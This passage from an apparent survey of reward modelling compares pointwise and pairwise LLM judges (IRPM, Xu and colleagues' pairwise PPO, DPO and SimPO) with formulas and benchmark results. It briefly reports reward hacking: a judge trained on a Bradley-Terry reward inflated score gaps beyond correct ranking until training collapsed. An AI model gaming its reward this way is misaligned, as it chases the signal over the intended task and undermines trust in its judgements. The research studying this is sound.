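A developer could also avoid converting verdicts into rewards by training a better pointwise judge. *IRPM* does this with ordinary preference pairs, so nobody has to grade individual responses. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques of the preferred response and four of the rejected one. Each critique ends in a score, and the judge never sees the two responses together. With $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ for the scores of the preferred and the rejected response, and $\bar{s}^+$ and $\bar{s}^-$ for their averages, the judge's own rewards are

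$$r_i^+ = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i^+ > \bar{s}^- + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_i^- = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i^- < \bar{s}^+ - \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The margin δ is 0 if the annotators called the preferred response "better" and 1 if they called it "much better". Suppose δ is 0, the preferred response gets scores of 8, 8, 7 and 6, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 6 and 5. The rejected scores average 6, so the judge gets a reward of −1 for the critique that gave the preferred response a 6, and 1 for each of the other seven. GRPO then reinforces the critiques with higher rewards.

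*IRPM* also tried using the Bradley-Terry probability as the reward, and training collapsed. The judge received more reward for widening the gap between the two responses' scores, even after it had ranked them correctly, and its scores drifted towards the extremes.

The rule with averages worked much better. On two standard tests of reward models, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained with it averaged 77.1%. A pairwise judge trained on the same 21,000 pairs averaged 77.7%, and a discriminative model 71.6%. Most of the usual disadvantage of pointwise judging was gone. The judge still gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs, but averaging eight scores per response reduced this to 0.47%.

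*IRPM* tested its judge by using it to train Qwen2.5-7B on general questions. Accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, which was higher than after training with a 27-billion-parameter discriminative model or with RRM-32B, a pairwise judge. When the judge scored each response four times, accuracy reached 56.6%, which was also higher than after training with RM-R1-32B, another pairwise judge. For eight responses, *IRPM*'s judge needs eight calls with one score per response and 32 with four. RRM also needs 32, because it compares each response with four others.

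Judging took 210 seconds per training step with the pointwise judge, compared with 560 seconds with RM-R1. Training the judge added 22 hours but shortened the policy's training by 61 hours. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B as the policy, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 53.3% to 65.0%. Training with known correct answers reached 66.6%, using four times as much data.

These scores don't depend on an evaluator's taste, because the test questions have correct answers. For the same reason, they are weaker evidence about chat or creative writing, where ranking methods are mainly used. The judges also differed in their training data, so the comparison can't show that pointwise scoring is better in general, but it does show that the poor results of an untrained pointwise judge in *RankBuffer* don't necessarily apply to one trained for the task.

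### Training on the pairs themselves

Xu and colleagues' pairwise version of PPO uses a reference-based reward, which still turns each comparison into a number. They nonetheless describe the method as working directly on comparisons, without the limitations of scalar rewards.

Their experiment is useful partly because the in-house model they trained has 70 billion parameters, far more than the policies in the three comparisons. It averaged 50.9 on their internal tests with ordinary PPO and 52.3 with the pairwise version. The pairwise version did better on six of eight public tests, including gains of 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, and 3.0 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It scored 1.5 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

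The source of these gains isn't clear, because the two runs also used different reward models. On familiar data, the pairwise judge picked the preferred response 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the pointwise model. On unfamiliar data, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to both better judgements and less reward hacking.

Using a reference also complicates PPO, because its value network has to predict a reward that depends on a reference the policy isn't given. In tests on a smaller model, giving the value network the reference improved results on five of six skills by two to three points. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value network.

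Other methods do update the policy from pairs without computing a reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes a preferred response $o_w$ and a rejected one $o_l$ and minimises

$$L = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but a response's score is now a constant β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the frozen model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and needs no judge if people have already labelled the pairs.

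Wang and colleagues included DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without the frozen model, among their baselines. On AlpacaEval2, the policy that reasons first scored 29.8 with DPO and 31.2 with SimPO. Training it with the 3-billion-parameter judge gave 31.4 with the probability reward and 36.4 with SCR. In this experiment, using a judge and reinforcement learning was worthwhile only with SCR.

DPO and SimPO were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they learned from a fixed set of labelled pairs, while the other methods learned from the policy's latest responses. DPO can use such responses too, if a judge labels them during training. Ou and colleagues tested this version as Online-DPO. It still scored lower than their win-count reward on AlpacaEval2, but about the same in story writing.
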